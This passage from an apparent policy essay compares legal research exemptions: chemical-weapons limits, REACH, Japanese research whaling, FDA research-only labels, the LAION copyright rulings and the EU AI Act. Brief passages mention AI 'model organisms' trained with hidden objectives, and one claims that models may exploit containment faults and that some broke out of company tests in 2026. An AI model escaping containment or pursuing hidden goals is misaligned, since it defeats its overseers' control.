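The treaty also restricts transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may send them only to another member, and both must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Hospitals and testing laboratories may receive up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, with notice given at the time of transfer instead of 30 days ahead.

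None of these quantities is safe. About 10 milligrams of the nerve agent VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 99 grams could in principle kill thousands. The limits make more sense for preventing a military arsenal, which would need many tonnes. They are less useful against terrorists. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of sarin, a danger that police and national criminal law had to deal with.

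### Why scale is easier to verify than motive

At a country's small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production line may not be set up for continuous operation. An inspector can measure the vessels, compare the ingredients the facility bought with its stocks, records and waste, and leave instruments on site. Inspectors from two countries hostile to each other should therefore reach the same answer.

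Inspectors can measure quantities, but they have no similar way to measure what a chemist intends, and much of the paperwork comes from the people under suspicion. Intentions can also change the day after the inspectors leave, without any physical trace, whereas a facility would have to buy more ingredients and probably bigger vessels to make ten times as much of a chemical.

Inspectors can also use quantity to test a stated purpose. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they must check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted the chemical. If a defence laboratory needs 200 grams a year to test suits but makes 9 kilograms, it has to explain the difference even though it is under the limit. Making exactly 200 grams would be consistent with honest testing, but it wouldn't prove that the chemical was used for that.

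These checks depend on inspectors knowing which sites to visit. Twenty laboratories could each make 99 grams, nearly 2 kilograms in all, and none would require a declaration to the OPCW. A government can also hide whole sites. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and said it had declared its chemical weapons, but in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the former Assad government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The treaty lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but for decades no government has asked for one.

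Inspections also have to be paid for, and the treaty's 1-tonne limit remains in force even if there is no money to check it. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, Britain welcomed a budget that provided for 241 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2027. By November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States hadn't paid in full. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the OPCW's head planned to pause operations in December to take stock.

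### How European chemical law treats research

In ordinary chemical law, the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, uses the same unit, but its aim is to protect people and the environment from industrial chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year must normally register it and supply safety information. The rules are lighter for two kinds of research.

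REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or chemical research carried out under controlled conditions using less than 1 tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017) explains that "controlled conditions" means measures to minimise or control people's exposure and releases to the environment. A laboratory might restrict handling to qualified staff and collect the waste. The tonnage limit applies to each company or institution that makes or imports the substance, so a university can't claim a separate allowance for each laboratory.

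Product and process research covers work such as trying out a new manufacturing method in a pilot plant. It can use far more than a tonne of a chemical.

| | Scientific research | Product and process research, 1 tonne or more |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Less than 1 tonne a year | No fixed maximum, but only what the research needs |
| Registration | Not required, as for any use below 1 tonne | Exempt for five years if the company notifies the agency |
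| Bans and special permits for hazardous substances | Exempt | Apply unless the particular rule makes an exception |
| Supply to others | Allowed, with labelling duties | Only to listed customers, never to the general public |

If a company makes 11 tonnes of a substance and uses 2 for product research, it notifies the agency about the 2 tonnes and registers the substance based on the other 9. The agency may impose conditions. When the five years end, the company must have collected whatever is left or show from its research programme why it needs more time. The agency can extend the period by up to five years, or up to ten for medicines and for substances that never go on the market.

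Under REACH, a listed customer who wants to use the substance for something other than research must wait until the manufacturer or importer has registered it for that use. The American trading firms that kept experimental radio licences for a decade faced no comparable deadline.

### Reading "scientific research" in the AI Act through REACH

The EU AI Act exempts AI developed and used solely for "scientific research and development" but doesn't define the phrase. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, proposes REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, as a starting point for interpreting it. Both laws mention scientific research separately from product-oriented research, and he infers from REACH that the two kinds of research differ in scale and purpose.

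His examples of scientific research include "model organisms", which are AI models deliberately trained to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so that researchers can study it. He also includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. OpenAI did some of this work on models with an architecture similar to GPT-2, which was already badly out of date. By contrast, he would count training methods that fix weaknesses in a company's current systems, and ways to make better use of its chips, as product-oriented.

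This reading would matter most for a company that uses an unreleased model to help build the next one. Its staff could truthfully call the work research, but under Pistillo's test it would probably be too closely tied to the company's products to qualify.

REACH supports the part about scale better than the part about purpose. The European Chemicals Agency says that product research below 1 tonne also counts as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions, as does routine quality control in a laboratory. A paint company that tests each week's batch can therefore be doing scientific research under REACH, even though its purpose is to sell paint. If the AI Act worked the same way, a company's small in-house tests of a commercial chatbot might also be exempt, which would blur the distinction Pistillo wants to draw.

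He also has doubts. Some clearly scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, without mentioning scale. But purpose alone would leave the boundary unclear, because a general discovery about how models learn may be used in the next product.

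### What would count as a tonne of AI?

Training compute is the obvious candidate for a quantity limit on AI, and some AI laws already use it as a threshold. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. A university that trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, so it could reasonably count as laboratory scale.

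Now the university downloads an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters and trains it further on 10 million tokens. This takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, a twentieth as much as the first experiment, but leaves the university with a far more capable model. Under a limit on the university's own compute, the second experiment would count as the smaller one. Including the original developer's compute would fix this, but many academics who study large models because those are the ones people use could then lose the exemption.

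Tonnage is a passable measure of exposure because, for a given substance, a larger quantity can usually reach more people. The closer equivalent in AI might be the number of copies running, how long they run and what they can connect to. One copy on an isolated computer creates less exposure than 10,000 copies with internet access and a company's passwords. An inspector could check the number of chips and their electricity use, but would need the operator's records to learn what the chips were doing.

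The comparison with chemicals fails most clearly because AI models can be copied. A chemist who has made 90 grams of nitrogen mustard needs more ingredients to make another 90, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes. A small stock therefore gives as little reassurance as a single vial of bacteria, which can multiply. A company can show an inspector that it has deleted a file, but it can't show that no other copy exists.

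The phrase "controlled conditions" is easier to apply to AI. An AI laboratory could keep the computers off the internet, limit who has access to the weights, log what the model does and have a tested way to stop it. An inspector could check all of these without asking why the laboratory was running the experiment. But a capable model, unlike a chemical in a fume cupboard, may find and exploit a fault in its containment, and some models broke out of company tests in summer 2026.

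The rules for product research may be a more useful guide for regulating AI than the definition of scientific research. A developer could notify a regulator of an experiment, name its partners, keep the model from the public and apply again after a fixed period. The regulator would still have to trust some of the developer's account, but it would know that the experiment existed and when to ask whether it had ended.

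## Claims of research purpose tested: whaling, laboratory products and AI training data

Many laws exempt research without limiting how much of it is allowed, so a court or regulator sometimes has to decide whether an activity really was research. The International Court of Justice had to decide this about Japanese whaling. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it for laboratory products, and two German courts have decided it for a dataset that companies used to train AI models. In each dispute, someone suspected that a business was being passed off as research.

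### Japan's research whaling

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling treaty lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales, and whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the treaty's other rules. The permit holder must process the carcasses as far as practicable, so selling the meat is lawful.

This exemption became much more valuable after the treaty's members agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 Antarctic season, and Japan began a research programme called JARPA the following season. Its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, followed immediately in 2005. It raised the yearly target for minke whales from about 400 to about 850 and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

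Australia sued Japan in 2010, calling its whaling programme a guise for commercial whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. It saw no need to decide whether the whaling was commercial, because the bans applied either way if the whaling fell outside the research exemption.

Australia had evidence that Japan had motives other than research. In 1983 a Japanese official had described the government's goal as "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic programme was needed for a stable supply of minke whale meat, which he said people prized as sashimi. The judges held that such motives did not determine whether the programme was genuine research. Governments often have several goals for one policy,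 and an official who wants to save the whaling industry may still be running a genuine research programme.

The judges also declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and a clear question to answer, but the judges thought these described good research rather than what the treaty required. Japan's scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data, so the programme broadly counted as research.

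The treaty also requires the killing to be "for purposes of" research. The judges therefore asked whether the programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives", and they expected Japan to explain its choices. Australia had to show only that the research Japan described didn't justify killing so many whales, not that anyone was lying. Japan could sell the meat to pay for research, but it couldn't kill extra whales to raise money.

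### Whales and papers

| Species | Target per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of zero | None |

Japan said it needed more minke whales because JARPA II would model how minke, fin and humpback whales compete for food. Such a model needs data on all three species, but by Japan's own calculations the planned samples of fin whales and humpbacks were too small to give reliable results. Japan's main ship couldn't haul larger whales on board, and Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the chair of the International Whaling Commission, the treaty's governing body. Japan never revised its objectives or its targets to account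 for these limits.

Japan also weakened its case by defending the shortfall. It told the court that a smaller catch could still produce useful results if the research ran longer or scientists accepted less precision. The judges took this as a further reason to doubt that the programme had ever needed 850 minke whales.

One judge asked what studies of non-lethal methods Japan had done before it set the targets. Japan produced a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement among scientists and an unpublished paper from 2007, both about the earlier programme. One reason the paper gave for preferring lethal methods was that they "could recover the cost for research". That reason came closer to showing a financial motive than the sashimi remark, because it was part of Japan's own scientific case.

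By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales between them and didn't address the programme's objectives. It also listed three conference presentations and eight papers for the commission's scientists, but six of those were voyage reports. Japan argued that it was too early to judge the results. The judges accepted that most results would come late, but the first six-year phase had already ended, and they called the output limited.

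The judges never heard from the Japanese scientists who had designed the programme. They couldn't tell how far sabotage by anti-whaling activists had reduced the catch, or whether Japan had cut it because people were buying less whale meat, as Australia alleged. The experts disagreed about the value of the data, and the judges left that question to scientists. The judges could decide without these facts because Japan's targets didn't fit its own research plan.

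Japan had submitted the plan to the commission's scientists before issuing the first permit, and the judges found by thirteen votes to three that it had met its duty to do so. A regulator who checked only whether Japan had followed this procedure would have approved the programme.

The ruling came almost four years after Australia sued, and Japan soon wrote a new plan. In 2015 it began another Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, about 60% below the old target but only about a quarter below the average catch. Japan also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources at sea, so Australia couldn't easily sue again. In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission, gave up Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites the whaling programme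 as a precedent for "avoision", conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, of the EU AI Act through its research exemption.

### How the FDA reads a research label

Companies that sell diagnostic tests in the United States must normally follow the FDA's rules for medical devices, and many tests need FDA clearance or approval before they can be sold. Products still in laboratory development are exempt from most of these rules if they are labeled "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The same label can cover tools for other laboratory research, such as chemicals used to look for a gene linked to a disease.

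A hospital laboratory can use chemicals labeled for research to diagnose patients, even though nobody has shown that the results are reliable enough for that use. A manufacturer may therefore be tempted to sell to the medical market under a research label and skip the studies that approval requires.

The FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) explains that labeling a product "research use only" doesn't by itself qualify it for the exemption. The agency looks at the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the label, which it infers from what the company writes, what its sales staff say and how it distributes the product. The guidance isn't binding, but its examples are unusually concrete.

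| Fits a research label | Suggests diagnostic use |
|---|---|
| Instructions for mixing and storing the chemicals | Instructions for interpreting a patient's result |
| General repair and maintenance | Help with validating a test for use on patients |
| Sales to laboratories that do research | Routine sales calls to clinical laboratories that do none |

If a company used to sell a product for diagnosis and now calls it a research product, but keeps the same advertising and customers, the FDA is likely to conclude that the product is still meant for diagnosis.

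Some manufacturers ask customers to certify that they will use a product only for research. The FDA treats such a certificate as one factor and still holds the manufacturer responsible for its own conduct. This is sensible, since Larry Wayne Harris easily satisfied a supplier of plague bacteria with a fake letterhead.

The FDA originally wanted manufacturers to do more. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a 2011 draft said a manufacturer should stop supplying any laboratory it learned was using research products for diagnosis. RAPS (2013), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that critics saw this as a dramatic expansion of the FDA's power, because the agency would judge companies by how customers used a product rather than by how the companies marketed it. University hospitals often use the same machines for research and diagnosis, so a cautious manufacturer might have cut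 off genuine researchers too. The FDA dropped the demand from the final version.

A manufacturer that knows a hospital uses its research chemicals to diagnose patients, but does nothing to encourage this, has a fair chance of escaping FDA action. The FDA also has little control over the hospital. In 2024 the agency issued a rule to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

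The FDA still acts against manufacturers. The law firm Mintz (2024) called an FDA warning letter about a research-labelled diagnostic product a "stark reminder". In a warning letter, which carries no fine, the FDA tells a company to correct the problem and raises the possibility of seizure or a court order if it doesn't.

### Weight-loss drugs "not for human consumption"

The research label has since spread to products that people inject at home. Websites sell semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients of the weight-loss drugs Wegovy and Zepbound, without a prescription. They are sold as powder in vials marked "for research purposes only" or "not for human consumption".

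In December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several such sellers, including Summit Research Peptides, Prime Peptides, Xcel Peptides and Swisschems. Some also offered retatrutide, an experimental drug the agency hadn't approved. The FDA reasoned much as it does about diagnostic tests. It concluded that the sellers intended the vials as drugs for people, whatever the labels said, because their websites described effects on weight, appetite or blood sugar.

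Marketing is good evidence of purpose because researchers and dieters want different information. A laboratory that studies retatrutide in cell cultures does not need a weekly dosing schedule. But a seller can learn from the warning letters, delete every health claim and leave the dosing advice to online forums. It would still sell the same vials to the same customers, but the FDA would have lost its easiest evidence.

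Sellers can also close one website and open another under a new name. In September 2025 the FDA turned to ingredients, issuing an import alert that lets border officials detain ingredients for this class of drugs unless the manufacturer appears to meet its standards. It is easier to check a foreign factory's standards than what someone ordering a vial online plans to do with it.

Purpose predicts harm better for these vials than it did for drones. Impure semaglutide does no harm in a laboratory freezer but may make someone who injects it ill. The label is supposed to prevent injection, but it fails when the seller profits from buyers who inject the drug.

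### Copyright exceptions for research and for everyone else

The LAION case concerned whether a non-profit could copy a photograph without permission. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital works to find information such as patterns and correlations. A computer usually has to copy the works first, which copyright law normally forbids without the owner's consent. A 2019 EU directive therefore created two exceptions, which Germany adopted as sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act.

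| | Scientific research (Article 3, section 60d) | General (Article 4, section 44b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes, in machine-readable form for material online |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed for research, including checking results, with suitable security | Only as long as the mining requires |

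Purpose therefore matters most when the owner objects. A photographer can opt out to keep a company from mining her pictures, but she can't stop a university from mining them for research.

To qualify as a research organisation in Germany, a body must do scientific research and either pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest all its profits in research or have a state-recognised public-interest mission. It can't use the exception if it works with a company that has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

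LAION is a non-profit association that publishes free datasets for AI research. The regional court's judgment, LG Hamburg (2024), records that its founders met on 7 July 2021 and that the two sides in the case disputed its purpose. In 2022 LAION published LAION-5B, a table of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a short description. The table contains no images, but to build it LAION downloaded the images from an existing list of links, used software to check whether each description matched its picture, and discarded the poor matches.

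Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, used a website that let artists search LAION's dataset, found some of his pictures, and asked LAION to remove them. LAION's lawyers answered that it stored only links and had no pictures to delete, and demanded nearly €900 from him for an unjustified claim. He sued over one photograph, which LAION had downloaded as a watermarked preview from a picture agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloads from the site.

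### What the two Hamburg courts decided

Kneschke lost in September 2024. The regional court held that research includes preparatory work, such as collecting data that someone may later learn from. LAION had published the dataset free of charge, so researchers could use it, and the judges did not need to know whether LAION had also trained its own models.

The judges found LAION's purpose non-commercial for the same reason. They looked at the activity itself and treated the association's organisation and funding as irrelevant. Companies could use the dataset too, but this didn't make LAION's own work commercial.

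Kneschke tried to show that companies controlled LAION. One of its founders was head of machine learning operations at an AI company, and another member was a research scientist there. He also produced a 2021 chat in which a founder had apparently agreed to give another company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The court found this insufficient because the two members' jobs didn't prove that their employer directed LAION's research, and nobody had shown that the company in the chat had decisive influence. The exclusion requires the same company to have both influence and preferential access, and Kneschke's evidence of the two concerned different companies.

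In Hamburg, the photographer Kneschke also had to prove these links himself, which meant uncovering the finances and internal arrangements of an association he didn't belong to. In the whaling case, by contrast, Japan claimed the research exemption and had to explain its own programme.

Kneschke lost again on appeal fifteen months later. The appeal court's press release, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), described the creation of the dataset as methodical, verifiable work aimed at later knowledge, and counted it as applied research. According to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the judges saw commercial access as a natural result of openness, since anything an association publishes for everyone is also available to companies.

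The appeal court went further than the regional court and held that LAION could also rely on the general exception. The regional court had doubted this because of the opt-out in the agency's terms. It suspected that LAION's software could have understood the terms, since it could already compare pictures with written descriptions. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the appeal judges held that matching a caption to a picture was not the same as evaluating long terms of use, at least in 2021. The terms were therefore not machine-readable, and the opt-out failed.

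If the general exception applies, LAION didn't need to be a research organisation to copy this photograph, and a company could have made the same copy in 2021. The research exception would make a practical difference only if the owner had validly opted out, which has become more common as websites have added machine-readable notices.

The dispute isn't over. *German federal court to hear landmark AI training copyright case* (CEPIC, 2026), from an association of picture agencies, carries a notice from the Federal Court of Justice about its hearing. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported in September that the court was poised to refer questions to the EU's highest court, including some about research exemptions.

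### The charge of data laundering

Critics call this arrangement data laundering. A company supports a university or non-profit that gathers millions of pictures for research, and the company then builds a product on the result. It would be taking a legal risk if it gathered the pictures itself. Andy Baio, an American technologist and blogger, made this criticism in September 2022, a few weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B.

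Stability AI, a London start-up, had supported LAION. Researchers at a Munich university and another company, Runway, developed Stable Diffusion using computing power that Stability paid for. The model's licence allowed commercial use, and Stability sold access to the model through its own website. In October 2022 investors put $101 million into Stability, valuing it at about $1 billion. Baio's other example was Meta, which had trained a video generator partly on more than 10 million clips that Oxford researchers had collected from the picture agency Shutterstock.

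LAION responds that it publishes an index of the internet, deleted the images after checking them and offers the index to everyone on the same terms. When it released LAION-5B, it recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it for finished industrial products. It also argues that open datasets let people outside the largest companies study and build AI.

The legal charge is weaker when a company trains the model itself, because LAION supplies only links. The company must download the pictures again and needs its own legal basis for those copies. It can't rely on LAION's research exception, so it has to respect valid opt-outs. The charge is stronger if a university also trains the model, because the research exception might then cover the second set of copies too, and the company would receive a finished model without downloading any pictures. Stable Diffusion came fairly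 close to this arrangement.

The ban on preferential access does little to stop a company from benefiting greatly from research it supports, because the company can benefit without special access. A free dataset is open to both a student and a well-funded start-up, but only the start-up can pay to train a model like Stable Diffusion on it. Stability's founder put the cost of that training at about $600,000.

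The Hamburg courts couldn't judge the whole process from dataset to generated pictures because Kneschke had sued over a single download. The regional court distinguished between making a dataset, training a model on it and using the model to create pictures. It thought that a dataset's maker couldn't foresee what the later steps would produce, so a general hope of producing AI images couldn't make the first step unlawful. Judging the steps separately gives researchers legal certainty, but laundering, if it happens, lies in how the steps are connected.

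In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its language models had memorised song lyrics. The court found that the general exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not memorising the lyrics. The judgment is under appeal. If it stands, collecting data lawfully won't protect a company whose model has memorised the works.

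### The same evidence under another test

Openness helped LAION in court, and it also made the dataset easier to investigate. Kneschke could find his pictures because the list was public. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 links in LAION-5B to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, though people had already downloaded copies, and published a cleaned version the next year. A company with a secret dataset would have faced neither the lawsuit nor the inspection. But the links were as harmful in a research dataset as they would have been in a commercial one.

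LAION might have passed the whaling test. Image models generally improve with more data, so it had a scientific reason for collecting billions of image-text pairs, and the paper describing LAION-5B won an award at a leading AI conference. Japan would have easily met the Hamburg definition of research, because its scientists were collecting data for later study, but it might have failed the non-commercial condition, depending on how a court viewed its sales of whale meat.

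LAION would only partly satisfy the FDA's approach. The association recommended using the dataset for research, which resembles an honest label, and it didn't sell the data. But under the rule that the FDA proposed in 2011 and later dropped, LAION would have had to stop supplying known commercial users, which is impossible with a file that anyone can download.

The whaling test is probably the most useful of these for AI research, because a regulator can apply it without defining science or getting a company to admit its motive. Suppose a company tells a regulator that it will study how a chatbot persuades people, using 10,000 conversations with volunteers, and then runs 10 million conversations with paying customers. The regulator could simply compare the two numbers. A genuine study might grow for good reasons, but the company would have to explain them.

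That comparison requires a plan written before the work began. Japan had to submit one stating the number of whales for each species. LAION had no such duty, so the courts had to work out what happened in a 2021 download from what the two sides told them years later. When the regional court ruled, the parties still disagreed about whether LAION had deleted Kneschke's photograph.

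## The EU AI Act's treatment of research, personal and commercial use

Unlike the judges in the LAION case, regulators applying the EU AI Act can start from the provider's written statement, made in advance, of what an AI system is for. The strictest duties depend mainly on that statement. The Act also exempts some scientists and private individuals because of why they use AI, so its rules depend on both the field in which AI is applied and the operator's reason for using it.

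### Intended purpose

A provider is anyone who builds an AI system, or commissions one from somebody else, and then under their own name either places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing a system on the market means being the first to supply it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even at no charge. Putting it into service means supplying it directly to a user (a "deployer" in the Act) for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose.

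Article 3(12) defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation. An inspector can check these sources more easily than a drone pilot's reason for flying, but the provider writes all of them.

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs as an example. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify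 Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a system predicting whether a particular person will become a victim of crime is high-risk, but one predicting whether crime will occur in a particular place is not.

Even in a listed field, a provider can avoid most of the high-risk duties if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk. It must write down its reasons, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

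The exemption for private individuals applies only to using AI. Article 3(4) excludes people who use a system for a "personal non-professional activity" from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts them from deployers' duties if the activity is purely personal. A father who uses a ranking tool to choose a babysitter would probably qualify, but a nursery that uses it to choose staff would not. If the tool is biased against older women, they can lose out on a job in either case, although the nursery will probably reject more people.

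Scientific research has a broader exemption. Under Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, the law doesn't apply to AI systems or models, or to their output, if they were "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. According to Recital 25, the aim is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Article 2(8) separately exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market.

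The word "specifically" limits the scientific exemption to systems built for science. If a psychologist runs a study with a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's provider keeps all its duties, because the chatbot wasn't developed for science. Data protection law still applies too, so a scientist who trains a system on real people's CVs needs a lawful basis for doing so.

### What applies in December 2026

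The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties but left the research and personal exemptions unchanged. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then.

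| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
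| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

A company selling CV-sorting software in December 2026 therefore has no high-risk duties yet, and may still have none in 2028. If a system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Selling a single unit before the 2027 deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model, which gives companies a reason to release early and then avoid significant design changes.

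The ninth ban combines purpose with capability. A provider breaks it by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden images. A provider also breaks it by offering a system that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, however the provider advertises it. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the images.

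The rule for providers is harder to evade, because an inspector can test whether the system makes the images. The rule for deployers may have a gap, because a man who uses such a system at home on a photograph of his neighbour might argue that this is a personal activity and that he therefore isn't a deployer. A court could find that violating someone else's privacy isn't purely personal, and he may also face criminal charges under national law. But the neighbour suffers the same harm whether his use is personal or professional.

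### A ranking tool with three builders

Suppose a hobbyist, a doctoral student and a company each write a program that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with the job advertisement, and that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems already apply.

Suppose a hobbyist writes a CV-screening program to learn programming and tests it on CVs she has made up. She isn't using it to recruit anyone, so she hasn't put it into service. If she then gives a friend a copy to choose a waiter for his café, she has supplied it directly to a deployer for its intended purpose. On the wording of the Act, she is now the provider of a high-risk system, even if she charges nothing. The exemption for personal use doesn't protect her, because it covers deployers and not providers.

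A doctoral student who wants to know whether ranking programs favour men runs his own program on old job applications with the names swapped. This is clearly scientific research. If the university's personnel office then uses the program to shortlist lecturers, research is no longer its sole purpose, and the university would probably become the provider. If a company pays for the doctorate in the hope of using the results, it is doubtful that research is the sole purpose, even before anyone is hired.

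The company develops its program for sale. Its laboratory tests are exempt, but once it releases the program or uses it to recruit its own staff, it has all the duties of a provider. It must manage risks throughout the program's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, and make sure the program is accurate and secure. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million.

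All three then post their code online for anyone to download.

| | Private tests | Use in real hiring | Code posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | No duties | Provider's duties if she supplies it to the café | Probably none, if she posts only occasionally |
| Doctoral student | Exempt as scientific research | Provider's duties, probably for the university | Disputed |
| Company | Exempt before release | Provider's duties | Provider's duties if posting serves its business |

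The company is the clearest case of placing on the market, because a free download that attracts customers is a commercial activity. The hobbyist can rely on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as non-commercial. Oddly, she may become a provider by giving the code to one café but probably not by giving it to the whole world, because the definition of placing on the market requires a commercial activity and the definition of putting into service doesn't.

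An open-source licence wouldn't settle the matter for any of them, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems.

### Can publishing end the research exemption?

Wernick and Meding (2026) discuss the student's case in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that a scientist can lose the exemption by publishing. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service for research, but it doesn't mention placing them on the market, and even offering a free download can count as doing so. According to the recitals, the Act applies again if a system reaches the market as a result of research.

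This matters because posting code and models is normal in machine learning. NeurIPS, another leading conference, encourages it so that others can check the results. Wernick and Meding doubt that scientists can safely defend publication as part of research, since a dictionary defines research as systematic investigation, and someone can finish an investigation without uploading anything. The Hamburg court took a more generous view when it counted LAION's publication of a free dataset in favour of its research purpose, but it was applying copyright law.

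It is harder to show that the student's upload is a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, the answer depends on how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is, who supplies it and with what intentions, and even a non-profit can act commercially. A doctoral student who posts one program with his thesis does not seem to be acting commercially by these criteria, but Wernick and Meding read "commercial" broadly enough to include professional work in general. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, that public authorities can be providers, and that the exemption for personal activity covers only deployers. They argue that if "commercial" excluded public bodies, the Act would not cover many of the systems it was meant to control.

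This last argument is weaker than it looks. A police force that builds and uses a system has put it into service, and so has a public institute that hands a system directly to the police. Neither case depends on a commercial activity, so a narrow reading would still cover both. It would mainly exempt non-commercial publication to the public, which is what most academics do. The wording about the research exemption supports Wernick and Meding, but the wording about commercial activity favours the student at least as strongly. His risk is greater if a company co-wrote the paper or plans to sell a version of the program.

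The legal scholar Michèle Finck has called the exemption precarious. She reportedly finds it hard to judge whether an activity is commercial, especially when universities and companies work together. Her point is more cautious than the claim that academic publishing usually falls under the Act.

Others think the Act barely affects research. Wernick and Meding quote the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who considers it "largely not applicable to research activities". They also quote the Commission as saying that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before AI "is marketed or put into operation". But this doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether an upload counts as marketing. Two other arguments for exempting publication are that EU law protects the freedom of science and that product safety rules concern finished products rather than research results. Wernick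 and Meding reply that an AI system may keep changing after release, so it is hard to say when it is finished.

Banned systems raise a different problem for researchers. If a scientist wants to test a commercial product marketed as reading employees' emotions, the research exemption may not cover it, because the product wasn't developed specifically for research, and the ban applies to use as well as sale. Wernick and Meding see very little room for such studies, although the studies could show whether a banned product still works after its maker claims to have disabled it.

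### Ways to publish with less risk

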